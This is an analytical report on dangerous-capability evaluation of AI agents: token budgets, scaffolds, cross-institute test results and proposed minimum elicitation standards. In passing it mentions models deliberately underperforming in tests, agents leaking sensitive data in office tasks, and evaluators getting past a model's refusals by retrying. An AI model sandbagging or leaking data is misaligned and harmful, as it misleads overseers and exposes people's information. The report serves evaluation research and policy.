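The results on prompts and tools don't rule out real effects that are too small for the test to detect. Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks produce 400 outcomes. Random variation is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success on every task. The score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The usual 95% margin for the difference is therefore about 7 points on Cybench, and about 5 on Intercode, which has more tasks. The margins are smaller if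 the model solves most tasks either always or never. But in the worst case, the test could easily have missed the effect of a prompt that raised the Cybench score by 5 points.

The variations were also modest, whereas Starace's large gaps on GAIA came from replacing the whole scaffold, and in some cases several tools at once. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites studies in which adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%. The agents in the joint exercise already had a command line and Python, so they could probably write substitutes for many of the tools they lacked. An institute that started with a poorer set of tools might have found a larger effect.

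### The conflicting results on temperature

The full report is inconsistent about which model's results depended on temperature. One passage gives Model E, and another gives Model F. A reader can conclude that the effect differed between the models, but not which of them an institute should test at several temperatures.

Other research also finds that the effect of temperature depends on the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 software repair tasks, ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. With a simple scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, so two institutes testing it at those temperatures would have published scores 11 points apart. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, so this smaller difference in temperature had no measurable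 effect.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much scores vary between identical runs. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then follow different strategies.

That range is a useful guide for joint testing because a run of 500 tasks with one attempt each has about as many outcomes as a Cybench run with ten attempts per task. If two institutes ran the identical Cybench baseline, they should expect their scores to differ by a point or two, and occasionally by several. They should check whether a 3-point gap could be due to chance before looking for its cause in their prompts or servers.

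### Why the larger budget hardly helped

UK AISI later found that larger token budgets can greatly improve performance on security tasks, but that older models got stuck early. If Models E and F were also too weak to use the extra tokens, that would explain why their results stayed flat with larger budgets.

The test also used a small increase, a single doubling of the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million. The increase could help only attempts that would have reached the lower limit, and the institutes examined how often that limit ended a failed attempt.

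Newer models have since shown clear gains on nearly the same tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* used 39 Cybench tasks and limited each attempt by cost rather than tokens. It used completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80.

| Model | Score with a stop at $0.80 | Score for the full run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
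| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved most of the tasks for less than $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing because its original runs had a limit of $0.75, so there was no spending above $0.80 to count. Neither result was caused by a weak model getting stuck.

An institute that sees a flat curve should find out why before it settles on a budget. A joint exercise would be a better guide to budgets if it included at least one of the strongest models available, although open-weight models are easier to share because every institute can run an identical copy.

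### Faults in the test environment

Agents sometimes fail because the test is broken. For example, a server may not start, or a program the agent needs may be missing. The institutes searched the records of failed runs for keywords that indicate such faults, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

A keyword search gives only a rough estimate. It can count errors that the agent fixed a minute later, and it misses faults that leave no recognisable message. It also can't show whether the agent would have found the flag on a working machine. But the gap between the two models is large enough to affect how they compare.

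Suppose both models succeed in 20 of 100 attempts. Each then has 80 failures, of which about 10 involve a fault for the first model and 32 for the second. If every attempt with a fault was bound to fail, the fair comparison uses only the remaining attempts:

- first model: 20 / 90 ≈ 22%
- second model: 20 / 68 ≈ 29%

The published scores would be equal, although the second model did better on the attempts where the environment worked. The true difference between the models could be smaller than the difference on those attempts, because some of the attempts where the environment broke might have failed anyway.

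Such faults are fairly common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites studies in which errors in tool use accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Some of those errors are the agent's own mistakes and should count against it, so a person has to read at least a sample of the records to separate them from errors the agent did not cause.

Sharing code can hide faults. If three institutes use the same faulty environment, they will probably get similar scores, and their agreement may look like confirmation. An institute that built its own version of the tasks might get a different score and discover the fault. Several members also read the test records, which gave the joint exercise another safeguard. These members included Canada and Kenya, which have no documented runs of their own.

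### The limits of a shared baseline

Dividing the variations among three institutes saved work and was a sensible way to find out which settings matter. But it can't show how much the institutes' results would have differed without the shared baseline. To measure that, each institute would have to receive the same model and tasks, choose its own prompts, scaffold and budget without consulting the others, and publish the result.

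Changing one setting at a time also misses effects that appear only when settings are combined. In an invented example, a larger token budget adds nothing by itself, because the agent's record fills the model's context limit and the attempt ends. Compaction adds only 1 point by itself, because the budget runs out soon after the first summary, but the two together add 12 points. Testing each setting separately would make both look nearly useless, but if institutes chose their whole protocols freely, one might adopt both and another neither.

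A joint test can produce fewer independent measurements than it has participants, so its result can look better supported than it is. Adan and colleagues found that six of the nine participants in the third exercise had run models, and only three of those had run the cyber tests. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. However, reports may leave out some of the smaller participants' work, and an institute may have chosen its role.

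The Network has since moved on to written guidance on making evaluations comparable. The smaller test by Singapore and South Korea is the best source of evidence on how much agent scores diverge when institutes build their own set-ups.

### Same tasks, separate scaffolds

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work. No one attacks the agent or tries to trick it. In one task it handles the paperwork for a new employee, and in another it handles customers' refund requests. The agent has to finish the job without leaking information, for example by sending internal notes to someone outside the company.

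The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the main test parameters. For each task they wrote between 5 and 15 conditions, which a language model marked as met or not met. Some conditions were about doing the job correctly and others about protecting the data. They avoided vague wording, so a condition might be that no email disclosed an access key, rather than that no email disclosed anything sensitive.

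Each institute then ran the test in its own environment, with its own scaffold and some differences in servers and prompts. A second language model played the user, and the institutes set up this simulation differently, which may have affected how quickly an agent used up its permitted turns. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for 660 runs across both institutes. Model A was a large closed model, Model B a large open-weight one and Model C a smaller open-weight one.

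| Measure | Model | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every condition | A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| | B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| | C | 2.1% | 0% |
| Correctness conditions met | A | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| | B | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| | C | 33.5% | 7.1% |
| Safety conditions met, where they applied | A | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| | B | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| | C | 63.5% | 59.6% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Model A's rate of perfect runs was almost five times as high in Singapore, a difference of 31 percentage points. With about 110 runs at each institute, that gap is far too large to be chance. The institutes attribute it to differences in set-up and scaffolding.

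In this test, scores depended more on the institute than on which of the two large models was tested. Model B scored 13.6% in Singapore, and Model A scored 8.2% in South Korea. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that B was the better model, but both institutes found that A was better.

Grading probably explains little of the gap, because the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers about equally often in both countries. In the 10% of runs that the institutes had people check, the disagreement rate for correctness was 6% in Singapore and 7% in South Korea, and the rate for safety was 18% in both.

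The scoring rule magnified the difference. Runs had a little over five correctness conditions on average, and a run counted as fully correct only if it met all of them. If an agent meets each of five conditions independently with a probability of 85%, it meets all five in 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of runs. With a probability of 73%, it meets all five in 0.73⁵ ≈ 21%. A 12-point gap per condition thus becomes a gap of about 23 points per run. Model A's actual rates of fully correct runs were 58.7% and 33.6%. Both are higher than calculated because failures tend to occur together in the same runs, but the 25-point gap is close to the predicted one. Results from two institutes with different scaffolds will therefore usually look more alike if the institutes publish the share of conditions met as well as the share of fully correct runs.

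Model C's safety scores were almost the same in South Korea and Singapore, even though it met only 7.1% of the correctness conditions in South Korea, against 33.5% in Singapore. The safety scores were close because the institutes left out safety conditions that the agent's actions never triggered. If the agent never sent an email, for example, it wasn't judged on whether the email leaked a medical record. For Model C in South Korea, this excluded 82% of the safety conditions and left only 47 judgements. An institute that underelicits an agent in this kind of test may not find out how much data the agent would leak when it works properly.

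Each institute also excluded runs that reached the turn limit, including 13 of Model C's runs in Singapore and 41 in South Korea. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered Model C's correctness scores even further, especially in South Korea. Institutes that want to compare agents also need to agree on how to treat runs that reach the limit, because excluding them can leave the worst runs of a scaffold that wastes turns out of its average.

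Some of the difference may also have come from the environments rather than from elicitation. The institutes traced many of the runs that met no conditions to confusing replies from the simulated tools and to gaps in the safety criteria. They planned to refine the test before the full report, and Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 12 tasks.

The January results can't show how much the scaffold, servers, prompts and simulated user each contributed to the gap, because all four differed at once. To help separate their effects, Singapore could run its scaffold and prompts in South Korea's environment, and South Korea could run its own in Singapore's. Each of the two new combinations would require 110 more runs per model. If Model A's score stayed near 39% whenever it used Singapore's scaffold, the scaffold would be the main cause. If the score instead depended mainly on the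 environment, tuning South Korea's scaffold might not close the gap.

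## Writing minimum standards for elicitation

A written standard could narrow gaps like the one between Singapore's and South Korea's scores by setting how much elicitation every tester has to do. Governments have agreed on general principles and on detailed advice for simpler tests, but they don't appear to have agreed on a minimum token budget or number of attempts for testing agents. The Network's guidance is also voluntary.

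### The San Diego consensus and the NIST draft

In December 2025, members of the Network met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from the meeting.

Under the agreed points, evaluators should describe each evaluation separately in their reports, including "what capability elicitation was undertaken", and explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also choose between measuring best-case and real-world performance, and design tests to reflect real-world use, for example by using a realistic scaffold or making the same trade-off between cost and performance that real users would make.

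That last point can justify very different token budgets. A shop won't spend $10 answering each customer's question, so a realistic test of its service agent would use a small budget. But an attacker might be willing to spend $10 to break into a system, so a realistic test of the same model's hacking ability would use a large one.

One open question was "Which measures should evaluators prioritise, including in capability elicitation?" Writing a minimum standard requires an answer, because the standard has to list what no tester may skip. The participants also did not agree on how flexible report templates should be.

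NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and links it to NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance that CAISI released on 30 January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were still emerging. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and no final version appears to have been published since.

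Developers can come under pressure to follow voluntary guidance if other organizations rely on it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly use evaluation results. If an insurer required tests that followed the NIST guidance, developers would have a strong reason to comply even if no law required it.

### The Network's best practice document

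The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document in July 2026. It is written for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) who run existing automated tests. The table shows the document's main advice on five settings.

| Setting | What evaluators should do | What they should record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Refine them by hand or with a language model, using tasks kept apart from the final test | Every change, the reason for it and its effect on results |
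| Reasoning effort | Choose a level that suits the purpose of the test | The level, alongside the results |
| Attempts | Make several per task, balancing precision against cost | The number, and how the score combines them (such as a mean or pass@k) |
| Model provider | Check early results against published scores and investigate large differences | The provider and any known details of how it runs the model |
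| Safeguards | Switch them on or off according to the purpose of the test | The choice and the reason, plus any attempts to bypass them and the effects |

The Network leaves agentic evaluations out of scope because agents raise further problems, such as how to design the scaffold and configure the sandbox. It refers readers to other work on these evaluations, including METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2. Its guidance on agents therefore depends partly on a document that was only a draft.

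The document also sets no minimum token budget or number of attempts. One institute could give an agent two attempts of 1 million tokens at each task, and another could give it ten attempts of 50 million. Both would have followed the advice if they documented and justified their choices, although the first might miss most of what the model can do.

The Network has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or which of its recommendations an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. These questions matter most to members such as Canada and Kenya, which have no documented model runs in the joint exercises.

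The French member institute, INESIA, has partly answered the second question. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first work out what decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. They should then start with lightweight tests to see whether more in-depth testing is justified.

This is sensible advice if a lightweight test can detect the ability. On a long task such as The Last Ones, ten short attempts would probably all fail, while a single long one might succeed at no greater cost. An institute with little money should therefore cut the number of attempts at such tasks before it cuts the token budget per attempt.

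### Agreements since July 2026

The Network intended its third joint exercise to help build common practices for testing agents, and the exercise produced suggestions. But after the members met in Seoul in July, the AI Security Institute still described agreeing on further best practices, particularly for agents, as future work.

Governments have since published several related documents. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans for best practice that could later inform formal standards, but stressed that the institute doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers. In the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (Government.nl,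 2026), governments described protecting citizens from AI risks as a collective responsibility. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

None of these appears to set a minimum for elicitation in agent tests. The most practical step may be the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), under which the two countries will share best practice and explore coordinated evaluations. If those evaluations went ahead, Canada's institute could gain experience of running agent tests without building everything itself.

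### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone further, although its requirements apply to companies rather than government institutes. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* for developers of the most advanced models. Under Appendix 3 of the chapter, companies that sign the code promise to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk of underelicitation and the risk that a model deliberately performs badly in a test. Suggested methods include adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing power, and training the model further.

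A company has to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario it is assessing. It also has to match the model's expected use, for example by testing it with similar tools. Since even an amateur attacker can buy a large token budget, a strict reading of the first requirement would rule out small budgets in most security tests.

The appendix also requires test teams to have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and enough time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. By comparison, UK AISI's middle tier of testing takes one to two weeks.

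A company's report to the AI Office must describe how it elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must update the report if its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model can now use much more computing power or because better test methods have appeared. These updates help the requirement keep up with the technology, which a fixed number couldn't do.

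The code's main weakness as a minimum is that "state of the art" doesn't translate into a number. One company could give its agents 5 million tokens and another 50 million, and both could argue that they had met the standard. The AI Office would have to decide who was right, and it may not have to explain its decision publicly, because companies can submit their reports through a secure channel. Other institutes might then never learn what the office had accepted.

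Companies also promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, and these need not follow Appendix 3. The results help determine whether a fuller assessment is necessary, so an underelicited light test could delay that assessment. The delay can't last beyond the model's release, because a company must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, but companies may show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026. None of this requires the AI Office, or any other government institute, to meet Appendix 3 in its own tests.

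### Registering the protocol in advance

Even a clear standard is hard to enforce if testers can choose which settings to report after seeing the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators define their goals, design the test, write a plan and register it before they start. Evaluators may depart from the plan later, but must document and justify the change. The proposal isn't official policy, though two of its ten authors work at the EU's AI Office.

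The idea comes partly from medicine, where most countries require researchers to register their plans for clinical trials. Carro and colleagues argue that factsheets completed after an evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable, because nobody can see what the evaluator originally intended. They designed the protocol especially for small and medium-sized teams, which often have no established way of running evaluations.

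Elicitation is a search, so registration has to leave room for changes along the way. If an institute registered one final prompt, it couldn't improve that prompt after watching the model fail. It could instead register how it will search: which tasks it will use for tuning, how many staff days it will spend, which scaffolds it will try and how it will choose between them. It could also commit to a token budget for the final run. If it then stopped at 10 million tokens instead of the planned 50 million because the early results looked reassuring, readers would see the change and could ask why.

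In other sciences, registration tends to reduce false positives, where researchers report an effect that isn't real. Governments testing for dangerous abilities worry more about false negatives. Registration prevents those only if the plan is ambitious enough, since an institute can register a weak protocol and follow it perfectly. Registration can therefore enforce a minimum standard, but someone still has to decide what that standard should be.

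### A fixed budget

The simplest minimum standard would be numerical. For example, the Network could require at least ten attempts of up to 50 million tokens each at every security task. Anyone could then check whether an institute had complied, and every institute would have results at a common budget.

Even a small institute could afford the final run. At about $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model. Tuning would cost more. Trying ten prompts at full length would multiply that figure by ten, and engineers would also have to improve the scaffold. An institute with limited money might therefore cut back on tuning to meet the token minimum, and its agent might then use 50 million tokens repeating its mistakes.

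A fixed budget also goes out of date quickly. When the EU published its code, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. If time horizons on security tasks keep doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI has estimated, two years will bring 24 / 4.7 ≈ 5.1 doublings, and models will be able to complete tasks about 34 times as long. Since each doubling multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2, the budget would have to grow by a factor of between

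1.6^5.1 ≈ 11 and 2^5.1 ≈ 34.

A minimum of 50 million tokens would then need to rise to between 550 million and 1.7 billion. This is a rough extrapolation, since the trend may change and individual tasks vary widely. But it suggests that a two-year review would be far too slow for a token budget, even if falling prices kept the cost manageable.

No single minimum suits every field either, because a high one would waste money on tests like HealthBench, where extra tokens barely help. A separate minimum for each benchmark would work better and could cover tools as well as tokens. CAISI has suggested standardising what agents may and may not use on each benchmark, partly to make results more comparable. UK AISI's decision to restrict internet access in its security tests shows that those rules would also need revision.

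### Continuing until the curve flattens

A standard could require testers to raise the token budget until the score stops rising, rather than set a fixed number. The budget would then depend on the model and task, so a weak model that gets stuck early would need fewer tokens than a strong one that keeps improving. Two institutes with different budgets could also compare their results more safely if both had reached the point where more tokens no longer raised the score. UK AISI's work on minimum informative budgets follows a similar idea.

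The cost is hard to predict. With McFadyen and colleagues' method, a tester can confirm that a curve is flat between 50 and 100 million tokens only by letting unsuccessful attempts run to 100 million. The strongest models cost the most to test because their curves keep rising the longest. Some curves may not flatten at any budget the institute can afford. A workable rule would need to set a spending limit and require testers to report if the score was still rising when they reached it.

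Small tests create a less obvious problem. Suppose that 2% of attempts would first succeed during the last doubling of the budget. The true slope would be 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, far above the 1-point threshold that McFadyen and colleagues use for a plateau. If an institute makes only 60 attempts in total, the chance that it sees no late success is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%.

It would then measure a slope of zero and stop. With the 355 attempts that UK AISI makes on its capture-the-flag tasks, the chance of wrongly finding a plateau is below 1%. So the rule would let the institute with the least evidence stop earliest. Requiring a minimum number of attempts, or a margin of error for the slope, would fix this but also raise costs for the institutes least able to pay.

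A poor scaffold can also flatten the curve. If an agent loses track of its work after 5 million tokens, extra tokens won't help, and the tester will appear to have met the standard. Running a second scaffold would reveal some of these false plateaus. Scoring can cause others, as when testers count only complete attacks on a cyber range and give no credit for earlier steps.

### A duty to disclose settings

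A standard could also let each institute choose its own settings but require it to publish them. The test software already records most of this information, so even a small institute could comply with little extra work. Readers could then see whether two scores came from similar protocols, and other institutes could repeat the test.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay by Canada's AI Safety Institute published by the ministry ISED, gives a general list of what evaluators should publish: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% isn't clearly better.

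The essay gives temperature and prompts as examples of settings. A duty for agent tests would also have to name the token budget, the number of attempts and the scaffold, because McFadyen and colleagues found that testers often leave such details out.

Developers' voluntary reporting on elicitation can be uneven. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reporting with the EU code's elicitation requirement. It found relevant information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Google DeepMind, for example, reported 43 runs of 45 minutes in one set-up and 16 runs of two hours in another, which lets readers calculate that each set-up had about 32 hours in total. OpenAI stated that it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not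 say in which evaluations. To prevent such gaps, a disclosure duty would have to require developers to report the settings of each test separately.

Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some details. A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards would also help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as the Network's members, and for developers. Institutes could then check privately whether their protocols matched, although outsiders would have to trust the institutes' conclusion. Token budgets and numbers of attempts rarely need to be withheld for security.

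Disclosing the settings does not improve a weak test. An institute that gives an agent one attempt of 1 million tokens can publish every setting and still miss a dangerous ability, and a minister who reads only the headline may not notice the token budget. The list of settings will also need updating. When agents ran for only a few minutes, few testers would have thought to report how their scaffold compacts its records. But adding a setting to the list is easier than agreeing on a new budget, and older results remain usable because readers know how the institute produced them.

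A disclosure duty is therefore the best minimum to start with. It would be more useful if it also required institutes to publish the score at half the token budget and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens. Both figures come from runs the institute has already done, and readers can use them to judge whether the score was still rising. The Network could then set a common token budget for a few shared benchmarks and review it every few months. It could require testing to continue until the curve flattens only when a government intends to use the result as evidence that a model is safe to release.

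## Comparing two institutes' published results

Published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, show how much readers can learn from the settings that institutes already disclose. CAISI estimated that the model was about 8 months behind the leading American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier, on short security tasks. DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of about 2 months.

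### How each institute measured the lag

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the model solves the task with probability

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

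CAISI estimated model ability and test difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro has 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 has 999, so Opus should solve about 75% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI then plotted ability against release date and compared the American and Chinese trends.

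UK AISI used a simpler method. It looked for a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with a similar average score and counted the months between the two releases. Using this method, it reported that V4 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months. But on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and already behind the best models when it came out. V4's lag on that test is therefore more than 7 months, which is outside the reported range.

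| | CAISI | UK AISI, short tasks | UK AISI, The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nine benchmarks in five fields; one on security, where V4 ran only a subset (size not disclosed) | 70 security tasks at four levels | One attack with 32 steps |
| Scoring | Mostly the share of tasks solved | Average success rate | Average steps completed |
| Scaffold | Inspect's ReAct agent | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
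| Token budget | 1 million weighted tokens (500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified) | 2.5 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| Attempts per task | Not disclosed | 5 | 10 |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum for V4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safeguards | Not disclosed | Repeated attempts that V4 refused; closed models' settings not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Internet access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
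| Where V4 ran | CAISI's own cloud servers | Not on DeepSeek's service; otherwise not disclosed | Not on DeepSeek's service; otherwise not disclosed |
| Main reference models | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Estimate of the lag | Fitted abilities and trends over time | Closest closed model | Closest closed model |
| Result | About 8 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |

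### Which differences could explain the gap

CAISI's estimate covers five fields and UK AISI's covers only security, which could explain some of the gap. For example, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its security skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institutes agreed on security, where UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its short tasks.

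This explanation fits V4 less well. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only security benchmark in CAISI's suite, V4 scored 32%, 14 points below Opus 4.6, although it beat Opus on all three mathematics tests. Counting only security might therefore lengthen CAISI's estimate.

Task difficulty is a more likely cause. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of hard tasks, whereas 43 of UK AISI's 70 short tasks are at the two easiest levels. AISI says that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, but it doesn't say the same about V4 and Opus 4.5. V4 may have kept up on the easier tasks and fallen behind on the harder ones. Its poor result on The Last Ones fits that explanation, though it could also mean that V4 struggles to sustain a long attack.

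V4's 32% is also partly a prediction. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate V4's results on the rest. If the tasks it ran happened to be unusually hard for V4, the score is too low.

The method of estimating the lag could account for another month or more. UK AISI's estimate has to be the age of an existing model. The stronger models it names, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February, so a somewhat better V4 could have cut the lag from 5 months straight to 2. CAISI's trend lines smooth out such jumps. Neither institute gives a margin of error in months, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between 5 and 8 months is chance.

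### Differences that probably don't explain it

CAISI's token budget is probably much larger than UK AISI's, though it looks smaller because CAISI counts weighted tokens. Output counts in full, distinct input counts at 23%, and all input, including repeats, counts at an additional 2%.

Take the agent from the earlier example, whose record grows by 2,000 tokens per step, and suppose the model writes 500 of those and its tools supply the rest. A budget of 2.5 million ordinary tokens stops it after 49 steps. After 200 steps, it has written 100,000 tokens, received 300,000 from its tools and read about 40.2 million in total. In weighted tokens, that comes to

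100,000 + 0.23 × 300,000 + 0.02 × 40,200,000 = 973,000.

CAISI's limit would therefore let this agent take about four times as many steps as UK AISI's. An agent that compacts its record rereads less, so its conversion would differ. But every token counts for at least 2%, so 1 million weighted tokens equal at most 50 million ordinary ones.

UK AISI repeated its comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, and again matched V4 and GLM-5.2 with the same closed models. The difference in token budgets is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless extra tokens affect results on CAISI's tasks very differently.

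Two other differences would make V4 look further behind in UK AISI's results, so they can't explain why UK AISI found a shorter lag on the short tasks. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models, and believes it probably underestimated them slightly. It also didn't use DeepSeek's own service, so it may have tested a slightly degraded copy. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing the company's result on a science benchmark. These differences might help explain the long lag on The Last Ones.

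### Differences that readers can't judge

UK AISI doesn't disclose its scaffold or reasoning effort, and either could have helped V4 more than the closed models, or less. CAISI doesn't disclose how many attempts it allowed, and multiple attempts could have raised its scores if one success was enough.

It is also unclear how refusals affected CAISI's results for V4, because its evaluation doesn't cover them. UK AISI found that V4 occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its compiled code), and got past the refusals by retrying. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, but left every model's trained-in tendency to refuse in place. If CAISI did the same in April and counted refusals as failures, its score for V4 may be a little too low.

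Internet access could also matter, because CTF-Archive is public and agents might find solutions online. Neither institute says whether V4 had internet access in these tests.

A few extra lines in each publication would have settled most of these questions.

### Criticism of CAISI's estimate

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three benchmarks produce most of V4's deficit. They object that CAISI extrapolated the result on CTF-Archive-Diamond, keeps PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's figures bear out the claim about the three benchmarks:

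| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | +5 |

But both models score at least 90% on four of the other six benchmarks, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. It makes sense for the harder tests to have more influence on the estimate.

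The weighting is easier to criticise because CAISI gives each field equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no results for abstract reasoning, so the 8-month lag for V4 and the 6-month lag for GLM-5.2 are based on different sets of fields.

Brand and Lambert point to an index from the research group Epoch AI, which also uses item response theory and shows a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek's R1. The AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the gap at 4 to 8 months, using external data. CAISI's estimate is at or just above the upper end of these ranges.

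Brand and Lambert also object to the simple scaffold and fixed token budget, and would rather test each model with its preferred scaffold and its own prompts. That would better measure what each model can do at its best, but it might widen the gap, since the closed models would benefit too. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does.

On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called ollin noted that two of V4's largest deficits were on CAISI's own benchmarks. The commenter preferred the explanation that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public tests. A less charitable explanation was that the American government had found American models best on tests only it could run. This second explanation doesn't fit CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public, or ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, but it could still apply to PortBench.

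Hartford, in *the demonization of deepseek*, accused NIST of political motives over its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, while calling this a personal opinion. That report had found DeepSeek's models behind on performance, cost, security and adoption. The V4 evaluation was more favorable on cost, with CAISI finding V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, on 5 of 7 benchmarks. This is some evidence against the idea that CAISI publishes only what makes DeepSeek look bad.

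CAISI doesn't appear to have answered these critics publicly, but it states in its evaluation that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and gave all models the same scaffolding and weighted token budgets. Benchmarks chosen in advance could still favour some models by accident.

### A procedure for comparing results

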